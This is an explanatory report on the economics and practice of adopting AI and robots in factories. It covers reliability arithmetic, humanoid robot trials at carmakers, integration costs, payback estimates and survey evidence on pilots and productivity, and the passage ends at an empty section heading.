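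Losses compound across the machines in a line, much as they do across steps. In a line of ten stations with no room for parts to wait between them, all ten stop when one does. If each station is available 99% of the time, the line is available about 0.99^10 of the time, or 90%. (The true figure is slightly higher, because idle stations seldom break down.) Replacing one station with a robot available 95% of the time lowers the line's availability to 87%. On a line that makes a car a minute, that is about 16 fewer cars a shift, even if the robot passed every test its maker set.

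A buffer, a small stock of parts between two stations, reduces this effect. While the upstream station is down, the downstream one works through the stock, and while the downstream station is down, the upstream one adds to it. At a part a minute, a buffer of five parts covers a five-minute stop. It would do almost nothing for the machine that stops for an hour, even though that machine has the higher availability of the two. With very large buffers, the ten-station line would approach the 99% of a single station. But buffers take up floor space and money, and an upstream fault can spoil everything in the buffer before anyone sees it. The stations feeding the buffers must also run a little faster than the rest of the line to refill them.

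### Rare defects

The inspection camera for cast brackets looked tolerable when 100 brackets in 10,000 were cracked, since half of its rejects really were cracked. But most plant managers would consider a 1% crack rate too high. If only 10 in 10,000 are cracked, a camera that catches 99% of them finds 9.9 on average. It also wrongly rejects 1% of the 9,990 sound brackets, which is 99.9. Only 9% of the roughly 110 rejects are then cracked, even though the camera is as accurate as before. For even half of the rejects to be cracked, the plant would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

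Such a camera can still be useful. Rechecking 110 brackets at a minute each takes a person under two hours, far less work than inspecting 10,000. But the plant will throw away good parts if it lets the camera scrap parts on its own, and it may miss real defects if the person rechecking sees ten false alarms in a row and starts approving brackets without a careful look.

Rare events also take a long time to test for. If a machine runs n cycles without failing, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 cycles therefore takes about 3,000 clean cycles, or 50 hours at one a minute. Showing that the camera catches 99% of cracks takes about 300 cracked brackets without a miss, and a plant that produces ten a day needs a month to supply them. Engineers can shorten that by cracking brackets on purpose, but the artificial cracks may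 look different from natural ones.

A good test result may also not carry over to another line, because models trained on data from one machine, line or factory often do poorly on another, according to Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*. Factories use AI inspection despite these problems. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, a BMW press release of June 2026, describes a system of cameras and sound sensors that checks cars during line operations and is now a company standard. BMW gives no detection or false-alarm rates for it, so outsiders can't tell how much rechecking it causes.

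### The step that sets the pace

Even a perfectly reliable AI system may not speed up a factory much. Suppose an order takes ten hours to pass through a workshop, two of them at one step. If AI makes that step ten times faster, the step takes 0.2 hours and the whole order takes 8.2, which is 10 / 8.2, or about 1.22, times faster. If the step took no time at all, the order would still be only 1.25 times faster.

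That is the favourable case, in which the workshop can use the time it saves. On a moving line, each station works on a different part at once, and the slowest station, the bottleneck, sets the pace. If three stations take 50, 55 and 60 seconds per part, the line makes 60 parts an hour. Making the 50-second station ten times faster doesn't change that, while doing the same to the 60-second station raises output to about 65, because the 55-second station is then the slowest.

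Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, built a model of the whole economy on the same logic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of many tasks, all of them essential. In its simplest form the formula is

Y = ( Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, and tasks are "weak links" when σ is below 1.

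When σ is 0.5, both exponents in the formula become −1, so total output from two tasks is Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 2, total output is 1. As the first task's output grows toward infinity, 1/Y₁ approaches zero, but total output only approaches 2, the second task's output.

For any set of tasks that accounts for a share s of spending, the gain from making them infinitely productive is

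new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case where machines do half of all paid work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. They report that GDP would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3, though the formula gives closer to 19%. At σ = 0.75 GDP would more than triple, so the gain depends heavily on how easily tasks substitute for one another.

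The formula also covers the two factory cases. At σ = 0.5, with s at 20%, it gives 1.25, the same limit as for the workshop order. As σ falls towards zero, the gain disappears, as it does when a plant speeds up a station that wasn't the bottleneck. The calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, though, so a plant that moved the freed workers to the slow station would gain more than the formula gives.

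Those are one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over decades, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of the past 70 years, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always have a person. Weak links delay explosive growth in this model but don't rule it out.

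The paper's historical estimates are less solid than its algebra. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks were automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". These estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

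Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to arrive sooner than they do. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replies to that kind of optimism that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. That comparison is fair for computers that did some tasks and left the rest to people, but it is less informative about machines that could also do the rest, which in a factory is mostly handling parts.

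### Humanoid robots at carmakers

Carmakers already use robots for welding and painting, but the jobs still done by people are harder to automate with conventional robots. Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, said in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that these robots usually suit a single situation, follow preset paths and have to slow down near people. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and use AI to see and move, are supposed to take over such jobs without changes to the building.

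The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a robot called Figure 02, supplied by the Californian company Figure, picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for welding. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" of robots already at work there. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one robot had practised outside production hours until some time in March, and that a single robot then did the same task in live production.

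According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 cars by the end of the trial. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Each cycle had to take at most 84 seconds, including 37 for loading three parts to within 5 millimetres. Figure aimed to load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to have no human interventions, but it did not publish results for either target.

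At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, while 1,250 hours is enough time for about 53,600 cycles of 84 seconds. The robot therefore averaged roughly one cycle every 150 seconds. The line may have stopped or run slowly for reasons unrelated to the robot, or the robot may have caused the delay. Outsiders can't tell which without a record of interventions.

The targets are also hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would still load about four fixtures badly each day. It would have to notice and correct all four itself, because no interventions are allowed. The robot's hardware also wore, and the forearm, which packs several joints and their electronics into a small space, failed most often. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

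That model, Figure 03, came to Spartanburg in 2026 for a different job, sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls it a "first demonstration" of a logistics workflow at the plant. So a year of experience in the body shop did not lead straight to routine use elsewhere in the plant. Ulrich Wieland, the BMW vice president in charge of logistics there, told reporters in June that the robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast" (The Star, *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*).

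Volvo is at an earlier stage. In late November 2026, its first humanoid robots, in Ghent, were still copying people to learn how to place components into two fixtures, Potter reported in *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*. The company plans a wider pilot for the first half of 2027.

Some Chinese plants have gone further. Gasgoo reports that a robot made by Galaxy General passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March 2026 and has since replaced people in moving and picking materials. Another robot has worked in mass production on a Buick battery line run by SAIC-GM since the same month, positioning to within 0.1 millimetres and taking about two seconds per unit. Both count as deployments by the definition used here, though each is on a single line. Neither plant has published how often its robot stops.

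Simpler machines are well ahead of humanoid robots in ordinary use. At Hyundai's factory in Georgia, self-driving carts have largely replaced forklifts, and flat wheeled robots carry finished cars to the testing stations. General Motors is trying robot arms without legs. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told *The New York Times*, in an article that The Star reprinted, that there are often simpler and cheaper ways to sort parts than with humanoids, which he called "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". His figures are not meant literally, but his general point fits Tesla's experience in 2018, when automation worked for welding and failed where parts were awkward to handle. A humanoid's main advantage is flexibility, and a plant that needs only one job done has little reason to pay for it.

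### How ready robot foundation models are

That flexibility is supposed to come from robot foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that they can adapt to many tasks and robots with little extra engineering. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) checked how many of a factory's requirements these models meet. Two of the three work at Siemens, which sells factory automation. They know what customers ask for, but their employer also makes money from the systems such models might replace.

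One study drew eleven groups of requirements from the literature on industrial robots and turned them into 149 yes-or-no criteria. A language model then read the publication behind each of 324 robot models and judged the model on every criterion, making 48,276 judgements in all. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 scored highest, meeting 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. The next four models each met about 11%. The table gives the results for eight of the eleven groups.

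| Group of requirements | Models meeting at least one criterion | Average share of the group's criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Benchmarking | 75.3% | 9.9% |
| Data needs | 70.7% | 9.7% |
| Robustness and reliability | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

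Robotics researchers publish about the groups at the top, while those at the bottom have more to do with whether a production line keeps running. Gemini Robotics 1.5 has the best adaptability score, 44%, but scores zero on precision, real-time performance, and cost and integration. Kube and colleagues also found no clear rise in scores over the years in any group. Real-time performance is difficult partly because the small computers that fit beside a robot are much slower than workstation processors, and a top processor can draw more than twice the power of a typical collaborative robot arm.

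A score of 12% may be too low, because the language model could only credit what a publication reports. A robot with a good emergency stop gets no credit for it if the publication doesn't mention it. The language model also tended to miss criteria that an expert would have accepted. For these reasons, Kube and colleagues call their scores a cautious lower bound.

The paper's own check gives less support to the second reason. Experts scored three of the models by hand, and the language model agreed with them on 96.6% of the judgements. But few criteria are met, so, as with the cracked brackets, overall agreement can be high even when many of the criteria marked as met are wrong. The experts accepted 31 criteria and the language model accepted 32, of which about eight were wrong. Its misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out, so the totals are probably about right as a measure of what the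 publications contain.

A laboratory's standard for learning from little data can be far from a plant's. The OpenVLA paper reports that its model needs between 10 and 150 demonstrations to learn a new task. The language model counted that as little data, but the human expert thought 150 was far too many for industry.

The catalogue has its own bias, since it describes a robot that can do almost anything while working among people. The spot-welding robots of 1970 would have failed most of the 149 criteria but were still worth buying, because clamps and fences made up for what the robots could not do. A plant with one well-defined job can use a model that scores 12%, or much less, if it is willing to build the rest of the process around the model. The scores are better evidence against the idea that one general model will soon work at any workstation without such changes.

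### How fast reliability is improving

All of these are snapshots, and reliability has been improving quickly. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, has published success rates for the same task at two dates. In March 2026 TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) described a three-hour trial of two humanoids at its car plant. The robots took nuts from a feeder and placed them in a fixture, which then tightened them. They succeeded 90.2% of the time and kept to the line's 76-second cycle, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The nuts were hard to place because the grooves inside them, small differences in grip and the magnetic pull of the positioning pin could all spoil the alignment.

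Four months later the rate was 98%, one percentage point behind human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The table shows what these rates mean for a shift, assuming a 76-second cycle, a stoppage at every failure and five minutes to clear each one.

| Success rate | Failures in an eight-hour shift | Share of the shift spent running |
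|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (March 2026) | 27 | 72% |
| 98% (July 2026) | 7 | 93% |
| 99% (human workers) | 4 | 96% |
| 99.9% | Fewer than 1 | 99.6% |

The row for human workers makes the robots look slightly better than they are, because a person who misplaces a nut usually fixes it in seconds without stopping the line. But the robots went from 27 failures a shift in March to 7 in July, a large enough gain that a plant manager who had dismissed them would have had to reconsider. The failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, halving every seven or eight weeks. At that pace it would reach 0.1% around March 2027.

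Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. The first came from a three-hour trial of about 142 cycles at 76 seconds each, so the 90.2% could easily have been 86% or 94% on another day. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out that the July figure came without a cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts. If the robots had slowed down to get more nuts right, the success rate would have risen, but the line might not have become any faster. The last fractions of a percent may also be harder to gain, since engineers tend to fix the common causes of failure first and are left with many rare ones.

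Xiaomi also gave its robots two new jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins. Both had reached 90% by July, about where the nut task stood in March. The new jobs involve flexible parts, so they may well be harder, and reaching 90% on them is progress. But the 90% figure suggests that much of the four months' improvement on the nut task did not carry over to the new jobs.

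Confirming a 99.9% success rate at the nut station would take only about 3,000 cycles without a failure, or eight shifts. But a car plant has hundreds of stations. If each needs four months of tuning, the pace of the rollout depends on how many the plant can tune at once. Better general models would speed up the rollout most by letting the next station start at 98% instead of 90%.

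## What does it take to fit AI into a plant that is already running?

A plant that buys a finished system avoids some of the months of tuning Xiaomi needed, but it still has to connect the system to its own machines, software and staff while it keeps producing.

### Installing one camera

Suppose the plant that casts brackets decides to install its crack-detecting camera permanently after a good pilot. An engineer from the systems integrator walks the line with the maintenance staff to find a spot where the camera can see every bracket. The integrator designs the mount, the lighting and a cover against oil mist, and the plant's electricians run the cables. If generations of technicians have modified the line, the wiring may no longer match its diagram, and someone has to trace it by hand before anyone can connect new equipment.

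A programmable logic controller usually triggers the ejector. This rugged computer reads sensors and switches motors many times a second. If the belt moves half a metre a second and the ejector is one metre past the camera, each inspection result must arrive within two seconds. The controller also needs a rule for when no result arrives, such as rejecting the bracket or stopping the belt. A controls engineer, usually from the integrator, writes this code. The work can stall if the plant has lost the original program or the one employee who understands it is busy keeping the line running.

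Many plants also run a manufacturing execution system, which tracks the batches that go through each machine, and an enterprise resource planning system, which handles orders and stock. Both need a record of rejected brackets. If the camera scraps 100 brackets and the planning system still counts them as stock, the plant will promise a customer parts it doesn't have. The IT department or an outside software consultant usually connects the camera to these systems, and either one has other work waiting. HiveMQ sells software for connecting factory data. Its *Industrial AI Pilot* describes pilots that succeeded but weren't expanded, partly because nobody had settled whether plant engineers, IT or data scientists would own the system.

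The model learns from labelled photographs, and only the plant's inspectors can label cracks reliably. They can't inspect while they label, so the plant either pays overtime or waits. They also disagree about faint marks, so a quality manager has to decide what counts as a crack. May, Cassel and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Artificial-Intelligence Systems in Manufacturing*, asked 26 European practitioners which phases of an AI project were hardest. About three-quarters chose data preparation, and about two-thirds chose each of deployment, operation and change management (getting people to work differently). Only 23% chose implementation, when developers build the system, although most of the respondents work in research and development and would be expected to find building hard.

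A camera that sends images to a server, or lets its supplier log in remotely, opens a path into a network that many older plants kept closed. Old controllers often carry out any command that reaches them, so the company's security staff have to approve the design and may insist on a separate network for the camera. Projects stall when the integrator asks for this approval only at the end. In McKinsey's *From pilots to performance*, a survey of operations chiefs, cybersecurity was among the three lowest priorities for AI spending, along with plant IT infrastructure and preparing the workforce.

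The integrator can't cut into the conveyor or rewire the ejector while the line is running. Plants save such jobs for planned shutdowns, often a week or two in summer and another at the end of the year. Experts quoted by Manufacturing Dive estimate that a stoppage of even a few days causes millions in losses and supply chain disruption. If a connector is missing on the last day of the shutdown, the camera may have to wait months for the next shutdown.

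Integrators usually test a system in their own workshop before delivery and again in the plant. *Robot price*, published by HowToRobot, a marketplace that matches buyers with integrators, counts both tests as engineering costs. For a camera that inspects brackets, the contract has to specify how many cracked ones it must catch, and the plant may need weeks to supply enough of them for testing, however good the model is.

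Operators and maintenance technicians need training before the integrator leaves. A night shift that can't clear a fault will probably switch the camera off, and it may stay off. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), 51.2% of respondents had no dedicated budget for AI training.

After that, the plant has to clean the lens, replace the lamps and keep checking a sample of the camera's decisions, because accuracy can slip without any part breaking. A new alloy supplier could cause this. When customers order a new bracket, the plant needs new photographs, labels and another test. Rajashekarappa, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap by Analyzing AI Deployment Challenges and Solutions in Manufacturing*, interviewed experts and found that a lack of plans for this upkeep was one of four main obstacles, along with infrastructure, scaling and skills. Manufacturers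 are used to equipment that lasts a long time with few changes, but an AI model needs continuous monitoring.

### The firms that do the work

Few plants do all this alone. Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, used tax records of sales between Hungarian firms and found that 95% of the firms that adopted robots between 2015 and 2021 got them through integrators instead of importing them directly. They infer robot purchases from payments to integrators, which might overstate the share a little, and Hungary makes few robots. But the smaller adopters were the ones that relied on integrators, so the difficulty of finding one matters most for them.

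Demand also grew faster than the number of integrators. Between 2015 and 2021, the number of integrators in Hungary rose from 234 to 309, while the number of buyers rose from 1,766 to 3,216, taking the average integrator from about 7.5 customers to 10.4. Some of that increase may be due to efficiency, but it is also consistent with a growing shortage. In *World Robotics 2025*, Müller (2025), the International Federation of Robotics' statistics director, calls integrators "quite often the bottleneck" for small and medium-sized firms.

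Most integrators are small as well. *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year* (Stieler, 2026) describes a database of 4,296 integrators, machine builders and distributors in 64 countries. Of those with employee data, 54% have fewer than 50 staff. A firm of that size can't quickly take on twenty plants when a better AI model comes out.

### What the robot costs and what the rest costs

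A 1982 industry survey assumed that the robot made up 30% of the cost of a robot system. A manager at the robot maker GM Fanuc told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that the share was sometimes only 10% (*Robots May Be Best Persons for Job*). Soska (2010), in *Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems*, put it at around 25% and gave the example of an aerospace company whose $100,000 robot became a $400,000 system. Soska's budget worksheets include costs for grippers, fences, spare parts, manuals, foundations, moving existing equipment, software engineering and separate training for operators, programmers and maintenance staff.

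Recent figures are similar. In Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman estimates that a complete installed package costs four to six times the price of the robot. Inbolt's own text applies the multiple to the integrator's fee alone, which would make the total higher. LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration* gives a breakdown for a typical robot cell, and All About Automation's *The Biggest Robotics Elephant of All* includes a vendor's claim of "30% Robot. 40% Engineering."

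| Source | Date | Robot's share of the system's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Industry survey | 1982 | 30% (assumed) |
| Los Angeles Times | 1991 | Sometimes 10% |
| Soska | 2010 | About 25% |
| Inbolt | 2020s | 17 to 25% |
| LANPDT | Recent | 30 to 40%, with controller |
| All About Automation | Recent | 30% |

A reasonable current figure is therefore between a sixth and two-fifths. These are rules of thumb from people who sell or advise on automation, and none comes from a representative sample of invoices. The shares also vary with the job. Inbolt quotes the head of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for use near people, as aiming for a total cost of less than $40,000 for a simple application.

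Software can be expensive to install even without a robot. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) takes its engineering costs from an IBM forecasting project that cost $1.77 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, mostly to pay engineers and subject experts. Annual maintenance was about 14% of the building cost. That percentage is probably more useful than the totals, because a bracket camera would cost far less and coding with AI has become cheaper since then.

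### A payback calculation

Suppose the bracket plant wants a robot that uses AI vision to pick up castings and load them into a machine tool. The figures below are invented but consistent with the shares above.

The robot costs $60,000, the AI vision system $20,000, and the gripper, fixtures and guards another $60,000. Engineering, installation and training add $100,000, for a total of $240,000. The robot replaces one operator on each of two shifts, at $55,000 a year each, which saves $110,000. HowToRobot puts yearly running costs at 10 to 12% of the equipment price, and 10% of the $140,000 spent on equipment is $14,000. The plant therefore saves a net $96,000 a year and gets its money back in 2.5 years.

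That assumes the plant makes the same bracket throughout. Stefan Nusser of Intrinsic, Google's robotics software company, told Manufacturing Dive that some processes run for only a short time despite the work of setting them up. Inbolt notes that even a slight change to a part can mean rebuilding the fixtures that hold it. If each new bracket costs $20,000 in fixtures, photographs, retraining and testing, and the plant introduces three a year, the yearly saving falls to $36,000.

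| Case | Up-front cost | Yearly saving | Years to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new brackets | $240,000 | $96,000 | 2.5 |
| Three new brackets a year | $240,000 | $36,000 | 6.7 |
| Three, and the AI is free | $220,000 | $38,000 | 5.8 |
| Three, and engineering costs half as much | $190,000 | $36,000 | 5.3 |
| Three, and each product change costs half as much | $240,000 | $66,000 | 3.6 |
| Three, with both at half cost | $190,000 | $66,000 | 2.9 |

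With five new brackets a year, the robot would never pay for itself. In the second case, every $36,000 of output lost during installation would add a year to the payback period.

The price of the AI hardly matters here, but a better model would cut the largest cost in the table if it let the robot handle a new bracket without a new fixture. An engineer who wants to know whether a new robot model will spread should ask how much it costs to set up the second and third products, because the model's success rate on the first doesn't show that.

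### What practitioners say stops pilots

Several groups have asked manufacturers what holds AI back, and the answers differ.

| Survey | Who answered | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | 26 European practitioners who work on AI in manufacturing | Data preparation, then deployment, operation and change management |
| Soileau and Harris (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing Adoption Study 2025* | 117 US manufacturers, mostly small | Lack of awareness (22%), no business case (20%), skills gaps (17%) |
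| Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* | More than 140 manufacturers | Implementation cost (43%), lack of expertise (35%), resistance to change (35%) |
| Manufacturing Leadership Council | Manufacturers, no sample size given | Data problems (63%), then skills, more than 20 points behind |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the surveys used different answer options and counted responses differently. Data problems lead in two of the surveys but come fifth in Deloitte's, at 30%. That may be because people who build AI systems work with the data every day, while executives mainly see the costs.

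The samples also differ in how far companies have got with AI. In Deloitte's survey, 84% of manufacturers report measurable value from AI, while in Soileau and Harris's survey only 11% were actively using it, up from 2% in 2022, though different firms answered each year. Deloitte sells advice on scaling AI, and companies with results to report are more likely to answer a survey about it. Another Deloitte survey, from 2025, found that 29% of manufacturers were using AI or machine learning at the level of a plant or a network of plants. All these samples are much smaller than the US Census Bureau's business survey, which covers about 300,000 firms.

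Soileau and Harris's results probably understate how hard it is to integrate AI. A firm that doesn't yet know what AI is for will name lack of awareness as its obstacle, because it hasn't reached the stage where connecting AI to an old controller could be a problem. For ordinary automation, which 37% of the same manufacturers already use, the leading barriers were high cost (21%) and the need for capital (16%). If AI follows the same course, cost will overtake lack of awareness as more firms try to install it.

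Among Deloitte's respondents, 79% named operational disruption as a risk, while 15% named the reliability of the system or model. The two overlap, since a bad model can stop a line, but the gap fits plant managers' responsibility for keeping production running. Intel, which sells chips for robots, found that safety concerns had delayed robot deployment at 55% of companies.

In Deloitte's survey, only about one in five AI uses had spread consistently across sites. HiveMQ's page lists the questions managers face after a successful pilot, such as what deployment at the other four plants will cost and whether the same model will work there. A good first result doesn't answer these questions because, as the payback table shows, each plant may have its own products, fixtures and controllers.

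### Where the 70% figure comes from

Articles about industrial AI often claim that 70% or more of pilots never scale. The figure seems to come from research by the consultancy McKinsey that covered much more than AI. McKinsey's *It's the last IT/OT mile that matters* describes a 2018 survey on Industry 4.0, a label for connecting factory machines, sensors and software. Companies were running an average of about eight pilots each, and McKinsey cited a figure of only 30% as evidence of slow progress, so the 70% seems to be the remainder.

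By 2021 the World Economic Forum was writing that "More than 70% of companies are still stuck in pilot purgatory". *Three-Fourths of Intelligent Factory Initiatives Stuck in Pilot Stages* (McKendrick, 2021) quoted that sentence, but its headline changed 70% to three-fourths and companies to initiatives. The share of companies that are stuck can't be used as the share of pilots that are stuck, because a company with eight pilots might scale two and still count as stuck.

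The 70% figure probably includes companies that had not begun. IndustryWeek reports that in a McKinsey survey of 400 people, a little over four in ten companies were stuck in pilots and another three in ten had yet to start, which together make just over 70%. In the same survey, 84% of companies had been in pilot mode for more than a year but only 28% for more than two years. These projects were slow, and some may have scaled later.

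Larger figures have even weaker support. IIoT World puts the failure rate of industrial AI projects "between 75% and 87%", citing unnamed "studies". Process Industry Informer gives 88%, from "a recent survey" that it doesn't identify. It also cites a 95% figure from MIT, but that figure covers generative AI projects meant to raise revenue quickly, in any kind of business. HiveMQ claims in a headline that 68% of manufacturers can't get past a proof of concept, but that number includes firms with limited deployments, which are already past that stage.

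The popular claim has a source, but that source did not measure a failure rate. Measuring one would require following a sample of pilots for several years and counting how many spread. The surveys support a weaker conclusion, that most manufacturers had not yet spread AI widely when surveyed. In McKinsey's survey of operations chiefs, about two-thirds were still exploring AI or using it in targeted ways, and 2% had embedded it across all operations.

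### Whether AI makes integration cheaper

AI can now do some of the integrator's work. All About Automation published an argument that AI agents should take over the engineering, the largest item in that vendor's breakdown. If the agents are good enough, the high integration costs above no longer apply.

The most relevant evidence so far comes from software teams. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI agents to write and check software. The best result came from a company with its own programming languages and hardware, which many plant controllers also have. Agents reviewing code there reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours.

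None of the 12 companies let agents finish a stage of the work without human checks. Seven used AI only as an assistant in everyday work, four gave agents limited jobs such as analysing faults, and one ran several agents together. One company avoided AI for the embedded code that runs inside machines, because reviewing and debugging it was still too hard. Another, in a safety-regulated business, required two people to review code. Four companies had gone further in experiments than in daily use.

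Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues blame two gaps: agents lack information that companies keep in scattered documents or in people's heads, and companies can't automatically check that the output does what they intended. Better models should help with some of this, and may have done so since the interviews. But they can't account for a wiring change that nobody recorded, and a person still has to accept responsibility for the result. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, which probably favoured companies already interested in AI, so the average manufacturer is likely further behind.

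Robots that learn tasks could cut costs more directly, because they need less programming and fewer fixtures. Even the 150 demonstrations that OpenVLA may need for a new task could take only an afternoon. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates that an arm that learned a job involving firm contact between parts costs about $60,000 as a whole system, with no vision system, custom tooling or work to build it into a production cell. The robot, gripper and controller account for $30,000 of that. Working around the clock, one arm produces about 75% of what a person makes in an eight-hour shift.

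If the operator costs $55,000 a year, the arm saves about $41,000 a year and pays for itself in roughly a year and a half, ignoring upkeep. If it did need full integration at four to six times the robot's price, the cost would be $120,000 to $180,000 and the payback 2.9 to 4.4 years. The paper's energy estimate implies a working life of about 20,000 hours, or 3.3 years at 24 hours a day and 250 days a year. So whether the arm is a good purchase depends on whether the plant can skip the integration. The calculation also assumes that the arm runs all night with nobody there to clear a jam.

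Makers of collaborative robots, which work near people and are easy to program, made a similar promise earlier, expecting customers to install them without help. Stieler calls that a myth, because even simple robots need risk assessments, extra equipment and knowledge of the process. Stieler's firm sells research on integrators, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but the growth in Hungary's integrators also suggests that customers still need them. Kube and colleagues found researchers complaining that industry lacks common standards for fitting new robot software into existing systems.

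In the bracket plant, AI could speed up writing the controller code, building the links to the business software, doing the first round of labelling and retraining for new products. It would do little to shorten the wait for cracked brackets to test with, the electricians' work or the time it takes a night shift to trust the camera. It also doesn't replace the safety validation that a robot cell needs before people can work near it.

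How much the faster engineering is worth depends on when the plant is scheduled to shut down. Suppose it stops only in August and at the end of December. A project that starts in January would be installed in August whether engineering takes five months or AI cuts it to two, because the system would be ready by June either way. If the project starts in May, cutting engineering from five months to two would let it catch the August shutdown instead of waiting until December, so AI would bring the installation forward by four months.

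## What happens inside a factory after it adopts AI?

A plant can install an AI camera on schedule and still make fewer brackets afterwards, because the staff have to adjust their work to it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from the US Census Bureau. The economists Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang, Zachary Kroff and Erik Brynjolfsson helped the Bureau write survey questions about AI for American factories, then compared the answers with the factories' production records.

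### Which plants used AI in 2021

The US Census Bureau asked about AI in a 2021 survey that plants must answer by law, and plant managers usually filled it in. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from about 28,500 plants, weighted to represent the whole country, and found that 22.8% used any AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same survey, estimates that only about 8% of production relied on it.

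About 91% of plants stored at least some of their information digitally, and 65% used predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast from past records. Plants that used predictive analytics widely also used more AI, as did those that spent more on cloud computing, but spending on a plant's own servers was not related to AI use. Large plants used more AI than small ones, and so did plants that set production targets and regularly reviewed their performance figures. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use of AI.

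When asked for their main reason for not using AI or for delaying it, 43% of the managers chose cost, 28% having no use for it, 12% lack of expertise, 9% employees' attitudes, and only 1% uncertainty about regulations or standards. These answers resemble those in the surveys on pilots, where small manufacturers also said they saw no business case.

### A loss of about 1%

McElheran and colleagues built an index of AI use that covers six functions (production scheduling, quality control, safety compliance, maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting) and specific technologies such as machine vision. A plant scores one for each item it uses and zero otherwise, including for technologies still on trial. The team standardised each item by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, added the items up, and standardised the total. One unit on the index is one standard deviation,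 a measure of how much plants typically differ.

Standardising gives rare uses more weight. If a share p of plants uses an item, adopting it adds 1/√(p(1−p)) to a plant's total before the final step. That is 3.3 points for an item that 10% of plants use and 7.1 points for one that 2% use. The index also measures breadth more than depth, since a plant that uses AI for a tenth of its quality checks scores the same on that item as one that uses it for all of them.

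Among plants with similar workforces, machinery, age and management, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, with a margin of error from almost nothing to nearly 3%. Without adjustment for size, industry or management, such a plant had about 10% more value added (the value of its output minus what it buys in), mostly because bigger plants use more AI.

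That figure may be too small. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, and their good management would then hide part of the loss. Managers may also misreport their AI use, which tends to shrink any measured effect.

A second comparison avoids part of the first problem by measuring each firm against its own past. It covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and assumes that almost none used AI in 2012. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI index was associated with a productivity loss of about 1.9%. This index covers only the technologies, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but they are about the same size and come from different data.

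### Where the 44% figure comes from

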